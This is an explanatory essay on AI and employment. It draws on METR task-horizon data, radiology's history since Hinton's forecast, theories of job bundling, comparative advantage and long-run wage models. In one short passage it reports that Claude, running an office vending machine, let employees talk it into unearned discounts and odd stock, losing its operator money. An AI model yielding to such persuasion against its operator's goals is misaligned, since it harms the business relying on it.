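The bigger doubt is whether success on such tasks carries over to a programmer's job. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart covers only programming and AI research and doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which takes judgement, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on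 Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding them for correct answers. This works very well where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and much less well where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Kinniment and colleagues do find models improving on hard-to-score work, so this weakness may not be permanent.

The same gap appears inside the companies that build AI. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure shows that programmers were still necessary, but not how many, because it doesn't measure how much human work each change took. "Steering" could mean writing one sentence of instruction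 or spending a day arguing about what to build.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI to examine the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates that forecasters derive from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the figure inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google, and he finds the gap growing. Forecasters extrapolate those estimates from models' general test scores, so the comparison is evidence against their forecasts more than against METR's own measurements. Real work involves half-finished code, unclear requests and colleagues who change their minds, and a good test removes most of that.

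### Law and writing

Models also do much better on neatly defined legal tasks than on legal work as it arrives in an office. *AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, published in The Argument in early 2026, cites results from a test called APEX. When the testers set legal problems as fixed lists of steps, the models completed 78 percent of them. The testers also gave professional work involving complicated files and several applications to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer without step-by-step supervision. The best succeeded about 25 percent of the time, or 40 percent after several tries.

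Small errors at each step could account for much of that drop. If an agent gets each step right 78 percent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, it completes a five-step piece of work only 29 percent of the time. But in the most common failure, the agents changed the files they were working on and then lost track of their goal. The scores are most of a year old, and current models surely do better.

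The Argument gives the example of a lawyer who is about to settle a dispute between siblings over a trust when the client suddenly decides to go to court. The lawyer has to drop the plan, keep the client happy and work out a new strategy without a list of steps to follow. Even if an AI can draft excellent settlement papers, someone still has to notice that the client no longer wants a settlement.

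Paralegals do more of the work that AI is good at. In June 2025 Hinton put them among the workers most at risk, and in August 2026 he went further. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him as saying that paralegal work was "more or less disappearing because AI can do that job better than people". (Washington, who was also there, reports him saying only that the profession could disappear.) The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of paralegals to stay flat until 2034, and gives AI as one reason. That is a poor outlook, but far from disappearance. The bureau's projection could also turn out to be as wrong as Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

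Writing has no equivalent of METR's measure, because no program can reliably check whether an essay is good. Chatbots can produce a competent essay on almost anything. The share of American students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48 percent in May 2025 to 62 percent that December, according to figures from the research organisation RAND that Buntz cites. But people who write for a living have to do more than produce a competent essay. They also decide what is worth arguing, check whether it is true and take the blame if it isn't. The philosophical arguments in METR's test matter here because a writer who can't tell a good argument from a bad one needs an editor to do it.

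When AI takes over a writing task completely, the rest of the job can remain. Rad AI, a start-up, sells software that writes the conclusions section of radiologists' reports. The software saves radiologists close to an hour a shift, which they spend on other work.

### What happened to the radiologists

Hinton made his forecast at a machine-learning conference in Toronto. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious that within five years, deep learning is going to do better". Deep learning is the training of large neural networks. His next sentence was "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." People who quote him usually leave that sentence out, but Chicago Booth Review includes it.

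Both deadlines have passed. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, collected most of the figures on what happened in the United States:

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists, over the past ten years | Up about 10 percent | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Training posts, 2025 | 1,208, a record, and 4 percent more than in 2024 | Mousa |
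| Average pay, 2025 | $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015 | Mousa |
| Average pay, 2025, in a study by Medscape | $571,000, up 9 percent in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Advertised vacancies, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Caseloads, 2018 to early 2025 | Up 25 percent | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The two pay figures differ by $51,000 for the same year, so neither is exact. The ten-year rise is also smaller than it looks, because American consumer prices rose roughly 35 percent over the same period. The staffing numbers show slow growth and a severe shortage. Caseloads have grown faster than the profession, so each radiologist is probably reading considerably more scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez heard complaints of burnout.

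Hinton's advice about training was therefore bad, and anyone who followed it missed a well-paid career. His prediction about the technology was more accurate. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, thinks that Hinton was qualified to predict that AI would learn to interpret images, but that whether to train radiologists depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise. None of the other AI researchers on stage objected, and Gans found the argument compelling at the time.

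Even the prediction is only partly true. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology. Some interpret images as well as trained radiologists or better, according to Knowable Magazine. But Mousa found that most models detect only one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them in a day. A model can be as much as 20 percentage points less accurate outside the hospital that supplied its training data. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

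Reading scans is also a smaller part of a radiologist's job than outsiders assume. Researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that the radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and changing how technicians carried out scans. These other duties only partly explain why radiologists kept their jobs, though they are the usual explanation. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, a department of 100 radiologists would have work for 64. The other 36 would keep their jobs only if the hospital found more for them to do. In practice, hospitals had plenty of work for radiologists because doctors ordered more scans for an ageing population.

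The 36 percent figure is also old, and it doesn't apply to every radiologist. A reader replied to Mousa that many radiologists now work from home, reading images all day and never meeting a patient. Jeff Chang, who co-founded Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift, which must have left little time for teaching.

Law and insurance protect the jobs of even those radiologists who only read scans. For software that assists a physician, the FDA requires the maker to show only that it performs as well as similar tools already on sale. Software that works alone must also detect and reject any scan it can't read reliably, and few products have passed. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed, and one of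 them, Berkley, sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

Gans points out that the insurers are worried about a real risk. A careless doctor harms one patient at a time, while a fault in widely used software could harm thousands before anyone notices. But a confident manufacturer can take on the risk itself. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, promises to pay for damage caused by its wrong diagnoses if the clinic has followed the instructions. So this barrier could fall as the software improves.

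There is also a medical argument for keeping the radiologist. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford asked readers of Knowable Magazine to imagine an AI that finds 95 percent of lung nodules and a radiologist who finds 90 percent. The two miss different nodules, so together they would find more than the AI alone, and 99.5 percent if their mistakes were unrelated. But doctors tend to trust the machine too much. In a 2004 trial, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while those without prompts found 68 percent. The software in that trial was primitive, but Knowable Magazine describes the same problem with modern AI.

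### Hinton's concession, and what radiology can show

Hinton admitted the mistake to the New York Times in May 2025. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to do most of the interpreting, and radiologists to become far more efficient and more accurate.

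This is a fair account of his prediction but not of his advice. He told people to stop entering the profession, which concerns the whole job and not only one of its tasks. The claim about direction is also doubtful. In 2016 he expected AI to make new radiologists unnecessary, and by 2025 he expected it to make radiologists better at their work. The second change would lead to the first only if radiologists became efficient so quickly that hospitals ran out of scans for them to read, which hasn't begun to happen.

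Radiology shows that AI can become very good at a job's most famous task without reducing the number of people who do the job. It also shows that an AI expert can be roughly right about the technology but badly wrong about employment, so Hinton's statements about call centres and paralegals deserve some scepticism.

Gans compares radiologists to the canary that miners used to detect gas. If radiologists had lost their jobs, other workers might still have been safe, but since radiologists are still employed, he thinks everybody can be more confident. That inference holds only if other workers are in a similar position. Programmers, unlike radiologists, need no licence, and no public insurer requires a human to sign their code. Most of the AI that radiologists have faced could also do only one narrow thing, whereas today's general models can read a scan, look up the patient's history and draft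 a letter to the surgeon. Radiology therefore provides almost no evidence about what happens when one system can do most of the tasks in a job.

Some people who cite radiology as reassurance accept this. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, as long as AI doesn't reach general intelligence. Hinton's claim in Geneva was about what would happen if AI did reach general intelligence.

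### Jobs as bundles

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu offer a theory of which jobs will stay intact in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*. Their theory starts from the "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI can do a piece of work without a person. Better AI makes the worker more productive until it passes the threshold, when the employer no longer needs the worker. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano compared AI below the threshold to cruise control, which has improved for decades without eliminating any drivers' jobs, and AI above it to a self-driving car, which would eliminate them all. The threshold is higher for messier work, such as work that combines many tasks or depends on relationships.

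This is why steady progress in AI could have little effect on an occupation for years and then a sudden one. The number of radiologists today is therefore weak evidence of how close AI is to the threshold.

Content moderation, the removal of forbidden posts from social media, is a job that splits easily. A moderator can judge one post without knowing anything about the next, the rules are written down, and a colleague can check the decision. Mousa reports that machines make 94 percent of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. People are left with the disputed cases. (Those percentages aren't a count of lost jobs, because no company would have paid people to look at every post.)

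Radiology is Garicano's example of a job that doesn't split. He lists three things that can hold a job's tasks together: the tasks have to be coordinated, doing one teaches you what you need for another, or nobody can measure the results of each separately. A radiologist who has talked to the surgeon knows what to look for in the scan. If the patient then gets the wrong operation, it may be impossible to tell whether the mistake came from the reading or the conversation, so it makes sense for one person to be responsible for both.

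But the tasks bundled into a job can be separated, and Garicano considers this a greater threat to workers than automation itself. If dividing a job and coordinating the pieces becomes cheap, AI takes over the difficult parts and many more people can do the rest, so pay collapses. Radiology may already be less tightly bundled than he suggests. A hospital that sends its scans to a radiologist working from home has separated the reading from the conversations. It could send the same files to an AI, and only the rules about signatures and payment would stand in the way.

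Garicano thinks the most durable jobs are those that rest on authority, such as running a department or deciding a dispute. Somebody has to be liable when a contract goes wrong, and people who can't judge whether a decision was right want at least a fair procedure. These needs don't depend on intelligence, so they are among the few obstacles to automation that superintelligence wouldn't remove by definition. He expects work based on authority and relationships to keep a double-digit share of the total, with most careers in the messy middle and only a few percent of jobs in the category that AI can take. Hinton would dispute the last of these estimates. Garicano concedes that economists lack good research on which bundles of tasks will survive, so his numbers are educated guesses.

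### Ng and Li answer Hinton

Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li made a less technical version of this case to Hinton's face, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. They were replying to his general view of jobs, which he restated there, and not to the Geneva talk. Besides his remark about paralegals, he returned to his analogy between strength and intelligence, and told the audience that many jobs would "go the way of ditch diggers when backhoes came along". (He also repeated that health care would fare better than call centres.)

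Li replied that every job she could think of consists of many tasks. She has spent a lot of time in hospitals with her elderly parents, and said that an AI that wrote up patients' charts or checked drug orders would help a nurse enormously. She complained that when people mention AI and jobs together, the unspoken word is "replace". Nursing suits her argument because the work is physical and social, but we can't infer much from it about paralegals, whose tasks are nearly all of the kind that AI does well. But according to Washington, Li also warned that "increased productivity does not automatically produce shared prosperity", and she called for education and investment to ease the transition for workers.

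Ng disputed that AI was eliminating many jobs. A chief executive had told him about a survey of laid-off workers in which only 1.4 percent had been replaced by AI. This is second-hand evidence from an unnamed company, and the survey leaves out people whom firms never hired. Ng also said companies still can't find enough skilled software engineers.

Ng's main argument was that AI changes the scope of a job. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* quotes him saying, "we're not laying off marketing coordinators". They use AI to take on more work and become what he calls full-cycle marketers. Engineers similarly spend less time writing code and more time designing systems. This benefits the marketer who gets promoted, but it doesn't quite answer Hinton. A full-cycle marketer does work that several specialists used to share. Unless the company wants several times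 as much marketing, it will need fewer people, which is Hinton's point about one person and an assistant replacing ten.

Ng's stronger argument is that people have context that AI lacks, from decades of conversations and a deep understanding of their own business. He sees no plausible way for AI to catch up "for many decades". This fits the APEX test, where agents lost track of what they were doing. But some of this context is in emails, documents and recorded meetings, which an agent with access to a company's files can read. Garicano makes the argument more carefully by stressing knowledge that people never write down and will share only with someone they trust. That knowledge is harder for AI to get, but it is also harder for new employees to get, and companies still manage to hire them.

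### When agents take on whole projects

All these replies depend on the assumption that a person has to coordinate the tasks. The best answer is that AI agents have begun to do that too. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes this change in the company's own work. Its agents used to write pieces of code for people to assemble, but now they run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025.

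In a smaller experiment, Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Claude ran it badly, according to The Argument, giving discounts to anyone who claimed to have a code and stocking tungsten cubes because employees talked it into doing so. The business lost money for months. Anthropic then added a second AI as chief executive to keep Claude focused on profit, and the business eventually began to make money. The chief executive was not very good either, and still allowed too many refunds. But Anthropic had now given an AI the task of keeping hold of the goal, which The Argument treats as the human part of work.

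If agents can easily coordinate other agents, there is less reason to keep the tasks in Garicano's bundles together, and jobs that looked safe because they were messy could be split up quite quickly. This is the most serious challenge to the reassurance people take from radiology. It applies first to work done entirely on a computer, where an agent can see everything the worker sees. At least until recently, agents were much less capable outside software. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects, which are complete jobs that clients pay strangers to do online. METR's horizon has doubled about twice since then, so the failure rate is probably lower now.

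Anthropic's own results also suggest that producing the work was only part of the job. A heavily redacted METR study published in November 2026 found, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the company. Engineers who ship eight times as much code may therefore be making about twice as much progress. That gap would make sense if the slow part of research is deciding what to try and working out whether it succeeded, the kind of judgement on which METR found models weakest. However, the two figures measure different things, and the amount of code is a poor guide to its value.

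Twice the progress is still a large gain. A laboratory racing its competitors will use that gain to do more research with the same people. But a company that needs only a fixed amount of software could produce it with about half as many programmers, even if AI never learns to do any programmer's whole job.

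## Whether people could compete for new jobs that AI can also do

Hinton claims that a superintelligence would be the cheaper way to do even new jobs, but that doesn't follow from its being better at everything. Employers constantly hire people who are worse than somebody else at every part of the job, and economists have been able to explain why since Ricardo.

### Why a slower worker still has a place

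The explanation is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to do so than another producer would, even if the other producer is better at making everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 memos or hold 20 counselling sessions, while a person can write one memo or hold one session. If the person takes over one of the AI's sessions instead of writing a memo, the AI can write five more memos in the time this frees. Together they hold as many sessions as before and write four more memos, so the person is worth employing even though the AI counsels 20 times as fast.

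Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he reposted with clarifications in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor produces $200, but the computing power the AI uses would produce $2,000 if it did electrical engineering instead. It therefore makes sense to use the computing power for engineering and leave the patient to the human doctor.

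The argument depends on scarcity. People have limited time and AI has limited computing power, according to an article on the economics site Econlib. If computing power were free and unlimited, a firm would have AI write every memo and hold every session.

Critics often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap computing will become. Smith replies that his argument holds however much computing there is, because a richer society also finds more valuable things for AI to do. He is right that using AI for one job has an opportunity cost as long as it could be doing another. But a person's pay depends on the size of that cost, which could be tiny.

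At present the best AI is fairly scarce. The chips that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, according to *Economic impact of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so if each did an hour of human work per hour, they would match about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so Smith's argument probably holds for a few years in work that needs the most advanced models. It is weaker for work that cheaper models can do, since the same chips could run billions of those. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, even the lower figure of 140 million would pass 3.6 billion in little more than two years.

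### The ceiling on pay

Suppose the computing for one session costs $40. If AI can provide an equally good session at that price, a client won't pay a person more than $40 for one.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of AI has fallen 13-fold a year. If sessions get cheaper at that rate, the ceiling on the person's pay drops to about $3 an hour after one year and 24 cents after two. The person's comparative advantage is as large as before, because the price of a memo has also fallen, to just under five cents, and the AI can still produce five memos for the price of one session.

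The two-year figure holds only if the cost keeps falling at the average rate, which it may not. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that AI companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the general rate lower, at 5- to 10-fold a year. Better chips explain only a small part of any of these declines, because chip performance per dollar has grown only 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The rest must come from sources such as more efficient software, smaller models and competition, and nobody knows how long those gains can last.

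| Yearly fall in the cost of a session | Basis | Ceiling after one year | Ceiling after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Average found by Roodman and Bye | $3.08 | $0.24 |
| 10-fold | Upper figure in *The Price of Progress* | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| 5-fold | Lower figure in *The Price of Progress* | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| 4.7-fold | Older abilities, from Roodman and Bye | $8.51 | $1.81 |
| 1.49-fold | Improvement in chips alone, from Epoch AI | $26.85 | $18.02 |

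If chips were the only thing that improved, the ceiling would take about 13 years to reach 24 cents. A counsellor could finish a career or train for another one in that time, but not in two years.

The example also assumes that test results carry over to counselling. Roodman and Bye used five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, none of which resembles talking to somebody in distress. Even among those tests, the yearly fall in price ranged from 7- to 10-fold for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Computing may not be the only cost, either. If every AI session needed $5 of human checking, the ceiling would never drop below $5. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall comes from investors covering AI companies' losses, since customers would eventually have to pay the full cost.

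Another problem arises if AI's efficiency improves faster at some tasks than at others. If the resources AI needs for a counselling session fell twice as fast as those it needs for a memo, then after a little over two years it would give up less than one memo to provide a session. The person's comparative advantage would move from counselling to writing memos, and their training as a counsellor would be wasted. Smith has a similar worry. He imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years before it is moved to more valuable uses, by which time the medical schools have withered.

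### Having a job and earning a living

Comparative advantage guarantees only that people have something useful to do. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, but that wage might not pay for food.

In practice, much of this low pay would appear as unemployment. If the ceiling falls 13-fold a year, an hour of the counsellor's work would be worth less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 after about eight months. No employer could then legally hire them for what their work is worth. Hinton's prediction of joblessness could therefore come true even though comparative advantage holds, because the new jobs would pay less than employers may legally offer or less than anyone would accept.

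AI would make up for some of the lost pay by making the things people buy cheaper. Someone who spends half their income on services that AI makes almost free, and half on food and rent that cost the same as before, could live as well as they used to on half their old pay. But that would hardly help if their pay fell from $40 to 24 cents. To offset a fall that large, AI would also have to make food, housing and energy cheaper, and these need land and materials as well as intelligence.

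Barnett's case for very low wages rests on those other inputs. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital such as factories and roads, and land:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × T^c

Here A is technology, L labour, K capital and T land, and the exponents add up to 1. A worker's wage is the extra output from one more worker. Suppose the exponents are 0.5 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.2 for land, and that AI can do everything a worker can, so running more AI has the same effect as adding workers. If AI quadruples the supply of labour and nothing else changes, wages halve. If capital quadruples too, wages still fall by 24 percent, because the amount of land is fixed. Technology would have to improve by 32 percent to return wages to their original level.

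Barnett thinks that technology could well keep ahead for many years, since AI would speed up research. But he argues that invention must eventually slow down, because even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. Wages would then fall. In the past, when wages fell too low to live on, workers died, and the shortage of labor pushed wages back up. AI doesn't need food, so wages could stay below what a person needs to survive. He guesses, without deriving the odds from the formula, that there is a one in three chance of wages falling that low within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century.

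Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that living standards could soar while wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. That conclusion depends on how a country shares the gains. Barnett now works with his co-authors on automating jobs at Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in the conclusion.

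### Workers and horses

Leontief's comparison with horses is the best-known example of workers whose labour is worth less than it costs to keep them. In the early 1980s he wrote that tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming, and he expected machines to do the same to people. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million early in the twentieth century to about 3 million by 1960.

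Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but people still stopped using them for that work. Smith, who takes the comparison seriously, explains that a horse needs stables in town and people to look after it. Once motor vehicles arrived, that land and time were worth more in other uses. (Feed wasn't the main problem, because calories had become cheaper.) A horse could still pull a cart, but the work was worth less than the cost of keeping the horse.

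The usual objection to comparing workers with horses is that people can learn new work. Former spinners became weavers and farmers' children became typists, but carthorses couldn't make that kind of change. The objection works well when ordinary machines displace workers, but poorly against Hinton, because he claims that AI will do the next job too.

Unlike horses, workers also own property and can vote. Smith expects governments to step in well before AI's owners bid up the price of energy beyond what other people could afford. In his 2026 clarifications, he says his argument can be read as support for limits on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need. These protections make starvation unlikely, but people could still be jobless, because voters can secure an income even if no employer would pay for their work.

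Another difference is that people sometimes want a service from another person, even if a machine could provide it. Horses have kept some work for a similar reason. Most of them are now used for riding or racing, where a tractor could not replace them.

### Work that growth can do without

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, works out what would happen to pay if AI could do any kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power. He assumes that some kinds of work need far more computing power than others, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

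He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods and doing science. If the amount of it stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth. He says it may include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics.

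In the model, AI ends up doing all types of bottleneck work. This is compatible with comparative advantage because, as Restrepo notes, Ricardo's theory never required both trading partners to specialise. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative prices. Suppose a growing economy needs more memos and more counselling sessions, and at first AI writes all the memos while people hold all the sessions. Adding computing power produces more memos but no more sessions, so sessions become more valuable relative to memos until the owners of the computers switch some of them to counselling. AI now does both jobs, and a person's session is worth only the computing it saves. If AI needs as much computing for a session as for five memos, that session is worth five memos.

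In this model, if it takes 50 units of computing power to replace an hour of someone's work, and each unit could produce $1 of output elsewhere, that person earns $50 an hour. People whose work isn't automated earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work. So people keep some jobs because they are cheaper than the computing, and they would lose those jobs if their pay rose much.

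Pay therefore stops growing while output keeps growing with computing power. If output rises from 100 to 1,000 and total pay rises from 60 to 70, labour's share of output falls from 60 percent to 7 percent. In Restrepo's model, it falls to zero in the long run. He compares about ten billion human brains, which together might perform 10^28 operations a second at the highest estimate, with computers in a distant future that perform up to 10^54.

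Restrepo's more surprising result is that workers as a group don't become poorer. He imagines moving a small but representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much per head as people did before AI. If wages outside the zone were lower than that, the economy could increase output by moving people in, so a well-organised economy would already have done so. Total wages with AI must therefore be at least as high as before.

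That can be true even if a counsellor's pay falls to 24 cents. The result is about the combined pay of all workers, measured by what it buys, so other workers' gains could outweigh the counsellor's loss. Restrepo also expects some sharp losses during the transition. If computing power is the main constraint, AI takes over tasks gradually and people have time to move to other work. If computing is already plentiful and the constraint is AI's ability, a breakthrough can automate the last task a group of workers still had, and their pay drops at once.

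Restrepo himself says the island argument fails if people and AI compete for something else that is limited. The workers in the zone would need land and energy, which AI's owners would also want. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both, while Barnett expects them to run short eventually. Much of the disagreement about wages in the very long run is about whether land and energy will run short.

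In *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian add rare minerals to the list of possible shortages. They also object that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already use a great deal of it, and moving from partial to full automation might not benefit them. The economists cite research finding that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job.

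Thompson and colleagues also doubt that AI will be cheaper than people soon. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would still make sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But that is a much slower decline than the 13-fold rate that Roodman and Bye found for language models and similar systems. The analysis also included the cost of fitting a system to each workplace, which doesn't fall just because a chatbot's answers get cheaper.

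Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. In his paper, he more cautiously calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work. Fortune's version also leaves out cost. Even a job that growth can do without will stay human only if the computing needed to replace the worker costs more than the worker's pay. Customer support is on Restrepo's list of work that growth may not need, but Hinton says AI already does it as well as people. It also needs little computing, so it would probably be among the first jobs to go.

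### Labour that can be reproduced

Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, argues that human labour has been valuable because it was scarce. For the last two centuries, firms could build more machines much faster than the population grew, and workers' pay rose as each had better equipment to use. That scarcity ends if a firm can add a worker by starting up another server. "If labor suddenly becomes reproducible," he told the Ai4 conference, growth will speed up even more, but he expects labour's share of the economy to decline, according to The Current.

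People could still earn more from a smaller share of a much larger economy, so this doesn't settle what happens to wages. Korinek's earlier model with Donghyun Suh, which Smith summarises, is more worrying. In it, AI leaves people with fewer and fewer tasks, yet pay can hold up or rise because the rest of the economy needs those tasks and only people can do them. When machines take over the last of these tasks, people are no longer necessary and can only do work that machines do better, so wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero. Good wages today are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do everything.

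Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that in the most straightforward models, wages rise once machines can do everything, because people and robots will still have different relative strengths and can gain by trading. It compares this to Italians earning more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But it also says that wages could fall to zero if people and machines need the same scarce resources.

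*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a wide range of possibilities up to 2030, in three scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point. In all three, displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations, so how they fare depends on which occupations still need people.

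For now, many people can do the work that AI does badly. In *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, Smith expects companies to hire generalists who keep finding and filling gaps in AI's abilities. Many gaps remain. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two highest on its index of AI capabilities, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. But jobs filling these gaps would last only until AI could do the work well. To compete with a superintelligence, people would need work that doesn't depend on being better at thinking.

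### Manual work

Hinton's Geneva claim covers only intellectual jobs. That limit matters because Restrepo and Barnett both get their results by assuming that machines can do physical work too.

If AI could do all the thinking but none of the manual work, manual work would become the bottleneck. An economy with unlimited architects would still need bricklayers, and by Restrepo's reasoning their pay would rise as everything else became abundant. It would keep rising for as long as robots remained expensive, and robots are unlikely to get cheaper as fast as software does. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of AI has fallen 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries, which has fallen by roughly 13 percent a year. If the cost of a robot plumber fell at the battery rate, it would take about five years to halve.

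In 2023, roughly 50 million of about 150 million US employees had manual jobs in construction, repair, factories, transport, farming, cleaning and kitchens, according to official figures. Another 35 million or so worked in office administration, business and finance, computing and law. If half of those office workers moved into manual jobs, the manual workforce would have to grow by about a third. That is possible over a generation but very hard in five years, and crowding could push pay down, as it did for the hand weavers.

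Manual workers also need customers. Chen (2026) estimates in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* that the best-paid fifth of earners account for 47 to 65 percent of American consumer spending. Their work is also the most exposed to AI. A lawyer who loses her job may train as a plumber, but she may also stop hiring people to work on her own house. Manual pay could therefore rise or fall, depending on whether the wealth AI creates reaches people who want houses built and pipes fixed, and on how soon robots can do the work.

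### Work reserved by law

When the law requires a person to do a job, the cost of AI no longer limits what that person can be paid. If only a licensed doctor may sign a diagnosis, for example, doctors can charge far more than the AI costs, however cheap computing becomes. Chen lists legal practice, financial advice and aviation among the regulated work where AI is more likely to help people than to replace them, at least in the near term.

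A little over a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, but that share is a poor guide to how many would keep their jobs. Legislators wrote most licensing rules to keep out unqualified people, without considering machines. A rule may also protect only a small part of the work. Suppose a lawyer spends an hour on each contract, including six minutes to check and sign it. If AI does the drafting, one lawyer can sign as many contracts as ten used to produce. Unless clients want many more contracts, the profession would survive with only a tenth of its working hours.

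Rules that require a human to do a job can change, and cheap AI would increase the pressure to change them. Few people mind a law requiring a human doctor when an AI consultation costs nearly as much. If the AI consultation cost 24 cents instead of $200, patients who can't afford a doctor would have a strong case against the law. Governments may keep such rules for work that depends on authority, such as that of judges and police, but few people work as judges.

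Korinek also expects much of the remaining work to involve governing and overseeing AI. The number of jobs would depend on how closely people supervise it. Epoch AI thinks chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents. Overseeing them would take between 330,000 and 1.7 million people with one supervisor for every 100 agents, or up to 17 million with one for every ten. Firms have a reason to use fewer supervisors, since supervisors would soon cost far more than the agents.

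### Work that customers want from a person

The ceiling on pay also assumes that clients don't care whether a human or an AI holds the session. Clients who want a human counsellor may pay $40 even when an AI session costs 24 cents, just as people pay for handmade pottery when factory mugs are much cheaper. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas writes that before industrialisation people knew the weaver who made their shirt and the baker who made their bread, and buying from them was partly a social act. If machines can make nearly anything, that human connection could be one of the scarce things people can still sell.

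Restrepo thinks this preference is weaker than people suppose. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that matched the world's best, knew them perfectly, never got tired and was always available. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI because it lacked the human touch, and they surely wouldn't. People who want a result, such as a cure, will mostly choose whatever gives them the best one.

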